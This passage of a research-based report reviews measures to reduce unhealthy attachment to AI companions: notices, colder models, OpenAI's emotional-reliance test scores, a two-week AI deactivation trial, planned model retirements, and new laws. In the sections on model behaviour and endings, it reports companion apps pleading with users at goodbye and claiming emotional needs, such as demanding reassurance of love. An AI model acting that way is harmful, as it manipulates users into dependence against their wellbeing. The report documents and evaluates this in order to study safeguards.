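The experiments with children don't show whether reminding long-term users that a companion is an AI would reduce their attachment. The children learned something new, but someone who has used Replika for a year already knows it is an AI. Van Straten and colleagues' results suggest that a notice about what the system can feel, such as "this companion does not miss you between conversations", might have more effect, though it might also be more upsetting. A trial could show long-term users either the AI notice,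 the notice about feelings, or no notice. It should measure loneliness as well as dependence, because a notice that weakened the bond but left people lonelier would be a poor safeguard.

### Changing how the model behaves

Making a language agent less relationship-seeking is the best-tested way to weaken a user's bond with it. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial found that such agents produce weaker bonds, but it did not show that weaker bonds are healthier.

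Everyone in that trial started with an unfamiliar AI. But when a companion that someone already loves becomes colder, the user may experience the change as a loss, as some did when ChatGPT became colder in August 2025. A company that wants users to be less attached would do less harm by making a new model colder from the start than by altering an old one.

Companies could also remove the pleas that some companion apps make when users say goodbye. This should make conversations easier to end, since people in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments left sooner after a neutral reply. But it would not stop companions from claiming to need their users at other times. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe companions that expressed needs throughout their conversations. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. When another user complained of being tired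 of studying, his companion turned the conversation to its own needs.

#### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on an attempt to discourage unhealthy attachment. In October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model after consulting more than 170 mental health clinicians. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy engagement from "emotional reliance", such as when someone shows signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This definition sensibly excludes people who merely enjoy talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of users showed possible signs of heightened attachment in a given week.

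It measured the new model's replies to such users in three ways.

| What OpenAI examined | Older model | Undesired replies after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Recent real conversations | GPT-5, August 2025 | About 80% fewer |
| 507 replies that clinicians rated | GPT-4o | 42% fewer |
| Over 1,000 difficult conversations that software graded | GPT-5, August 2025 | Down from about 49% to 2% of replies |

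(The last row uses the more exact scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.)

The software's results are much more favourable than the clinicians' ratings, although the two comparisons used different older models. Across all the mental health topics OpenAI tested, clinicians agreed with each other on what a good reply was 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

All three measurements assess what ChatGPT wrote, and a better reply does not necessarily reduce a user's attachment. In OpenAI's example, a user says that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT writes that it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and encourages the user to connect with others. This advice is sound, but the reply also mentions that ChatGPT is available at any time and ends with a question about what makes talking to it feel easier, which invites the user to keep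 confiding in it. After reading the reply, someone might phone a friend, or might feel understood and keep talking to ChatGPT for another hour.

OpenAI could have tested the update's effects by giving it to a random half of its users first and comparing the two groups' later use, loneliness and contact with friends. Even then, a fall in use might not mean less unhealthy attachment, because users who disliked the new replies could have moved to a companion app.

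#### Do the improvements last?

OpenAI added emotional reliance to its safety tests before releasing GPT-5.1, so each new model now gets a score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on models released in August 2026, gives results from two tests of emotional reliance. In one, software simulates a difficult user over a long conversation, and OpenAI measures the share of the model's messages that comply with its policy. The other uses difficult cases involving teenagers, for whom the policy is stricter.

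| Model | Long simulated conversations | Teen cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% | – |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 96.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 96.5% | 92.7% |

These scores are high but have not risen steadily. In long conversations, the share of messages that broke the policy rose from 1.1 per cent with the June update to 3.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI considers the two models comparable on this test and saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users. Still, an improvement in one version may not carry over to the next, so a company has to check again after every update.

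OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to engage in romantic roleplay with teenagers or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. In OpenAI's tests, the new models handled teenagers' questions about eating disorders much better than the old ones, but did no better on emotional reliance. OpenAI chose hard cases for these tests, so they don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

An outside assessment of ChatGPT's general safety for teenagers was less favourable. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026 and found that it failed in five key areas. Like OpenAI's scores, this is a judgement of the chatbot, not a measurement of how attached teenagers became to it.

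### Limiting use

OpenAI also added reminders to take a break during long sessions, including for teenagers, but it doesn't report whether people stopped when they saw one. A reminder seems more likely to help someone who can't stop asking ChatGPT questions about a topic than someone attached to ChatGPT, who can close the app and still miss it. As Khan and Blagrove argue, hours of use don't establish attachment, so a drop in hours doesn't show that attachment has weakened.

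In November 2025, Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18. The effect on attachment is hard to measure because the change applied to all minors at once, which left no comparison group of the same age, and because teenagers could move to another app. Researchers could still compare 17-year-olds with users who had just turned 18, since the two groups differ little except in their access to the chats.

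#### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran a controlled trial of giving up AI assistants altogether. They recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to stop for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from any device. The one-day group was the control, and its members stopped for a day so that both groups would have similar expectations and fewer people would drop out.

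Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the 14-day group. If 100 people stood in a line from least to most lonely, this would move someone in the middle about four places toward the less lonely end. Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, the difference was slightly larger, at 0.16 standard deviations. The 14-day group had also seen more people in person and felt more supported. Their working time, mood and general psychological wellbeing did not change significantly.

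Zhao and colleagues think that AI had been replacing small exchanges with other people. Without ChatGPT, some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. About 8 per cent of the written answers from the 14-day group mentioned turning to people instead, while 42 per cent reported little or no change in their social lives. A mediation analysis suggests that more time with people and more satisfying contact after one week explained part of the later fall in loneliness. Loneliness also fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but the size of the fall didn't depend on how much time they usually spent with AI each day.

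The result is plausible but tentative. Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect an effect three times as large as the one they found, and the main result was only moderately significant (p = 0.028). Participants knew how long they had to stop, and may have expected to feel better after two weeks. About 26 per cent of the control group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the 14-day group, but correcting for this gave similar results.

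The trial is even weaker evidence about attachment. Of the participants, 84 per cent used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Only 3.2 per cent of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. The outcome closest to unhealthy attachment was problematic use, which did not differ significantly between the groups two weeks after the trial. People in the 14-day group said they were using AI less by then, but the usage records shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference.

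Two weeks without an AI companion might leave someone lonelier if she tells it things she tells nobody else. She may have no replacement for it, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes can ask her mother. The trial probably included few people who confide in a companion this way, because everyone who took part was willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Zhao and colleagues don't recommend abstinence even for ordinary users, because AI is so useful. They would prefer assistants that encourage people to work with and talk to each other.

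#### How users try to stop

Some people who consider themselves addicted to chatbots try to cut back on their own. Shen and colleagues found that the methods these people described as helpful depended on how they used the chatbot. Replacing the chatbot with something else may work better for people who lose themselves in roleplay than for others. This makes sense if roleplayers mainly want a story, which they could also get from a novel or a game. A person who misses one particular companion would presumably find a substitute less satisfying.

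These are Reddit users' own opinions of what helped. There was no control group, and someone who credits a new hobby might have lost interest in the chatbot anyway. For other behavioural addictions, Shen and colleagues list therapy, medication, monitoring and peer support as successful strategies. Researchers have not yet established which of these help people attached to a chatbot.

### Planning the ending

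Companies can also try to make the loss of a machine less painful. Robot researchers have some practice with this, because they have to take the robot away after every experiment. In van Straten and colleagues' study, the experimenter led each child out of the room before anyone switched the NAO robot off. After all the children had taken part, she showed each class a picture of the program that controlled the robot, answered questions and gave everyone a small gift.

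This was an ethical precaution, and nobody compared it with a more abrupt ending. However, Van Straten and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Turkle and colleagues let children play with a robot, then explained how it worked and let the children control it. The children's feelings of companionship did not change. An honest explanation at the end may therefore correct a child's beliefs without spoiling the memory of the robot.

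Commercial robots such as Jibo and Moxie were shut down with less care. Yang and colleagues propose a framework for sharing responsibility for children who bond with robots, so that decisions about how to end a robot's service don't fall to whoever is left when the company runs out of money.

Companies that retire language models could plan ahead more easily, since they usually choose the date. The earlier withdrawals suggest what might help:

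- notice well in advance
- a copy of the user's conversations and the companion's persona
- a period when both the old and the new model are available
- a clear statement of whether the decision is final

The last of these may help users accept the loss instead of trying to bring the companion back. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources, also recommends telling users about safety-relevant changes in a public log. Such a log could have warned Replika's users about the changes in 2023.

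A farewell from the companion itself is riskier, because an agent that says how much it will miss its user is making the kind of plea that other measures try to remove. A company could test which ending works better by retiring a model on different dates for randomly chosen groups of users, with a plain notice for some and a farewell conversation for others. Users who still had the model would serve as a control group.

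### What New York, California and China require

New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a companion to state that it is not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires reminders every three hours only for users the company knows are minors, and these must also suggest a break. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's objection therefore applies more to New York's law, because its repeated reminders also reach isolated adults. Both laws require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

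Since July 2026, China has had rules that forbid AI services to "excessively cater to users", induce emotional dependence or addiction, or damage users' real relationships, TechRadar's *'Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful'* reports. The rules also restrict romantic relationships between AI and children, and companion chatbots must undergo safety evaluations.

The rules quickly led Qwen and Doubao to drop their companion features, but that doesn't show users became less dependent. Changes prompted by safety concerns can also distress users, as happened with Replika in 2023.

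None of the three governments seems to have published a measurement of its rules' effect on attachment. New York offers the best chance of one, because researchers could survey companion users there and in a state without such a law. That comparison would work only if companies don't show the same reminders everywhere. Li and colleagues likewise present their proposals for safer companions as an agenda for evaluation, not a validated standard.

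### The measures compared

The table ranks the measures by how well researchers have tested their effects on people, not by how much the measures help.

| Measure | What researchers measured | Control group? | Result | Known or suspected side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less relationship-seeking model | Separation distress, reliance, wellbeing | Yes, over four weeks | Weaker bond; no change in wellbeing | People like the AI less; cooling an existing companion may cause grief |
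| Explaining to children what a robot lacks | Closeness, trust | Yes, after one meeting | Less trust in two of three experiments, less closeness in one | Lower trust may hinder teaching |
| Stopping for two weeks | Loneliness, social contact, problematic use | Yes, with a one-day stop | Slightly less loneliness; no significant change in problematic use | Some people reported worse social contact; effect on attached users unknown |
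| No pleas at farewell | Time spent after saying goodbye | Yes, with a new chatbot | People leave sooner | None known |
| Training a model to discourage reliance | The model's replies | Older models, but no comparison of users | Fewer undesired replies | Unknown |
| Users' own methods | Users' opinions | No | Perceived helpfulness varies with the type of use | Unknown |
| Reminders that a chatbot is not human | Nothing yet in long-term users | No | Unknown | May distress isolated people |
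| Break reminders | No published effect on attachment | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Planned farewells | No comparison with abrupt endings | No | Unknown | An emotional farewell may deepen the loss |
| Bans on companion features or on chats for minors | Changes to the product | No | Less access | Sudden loss; users may move to other apps |
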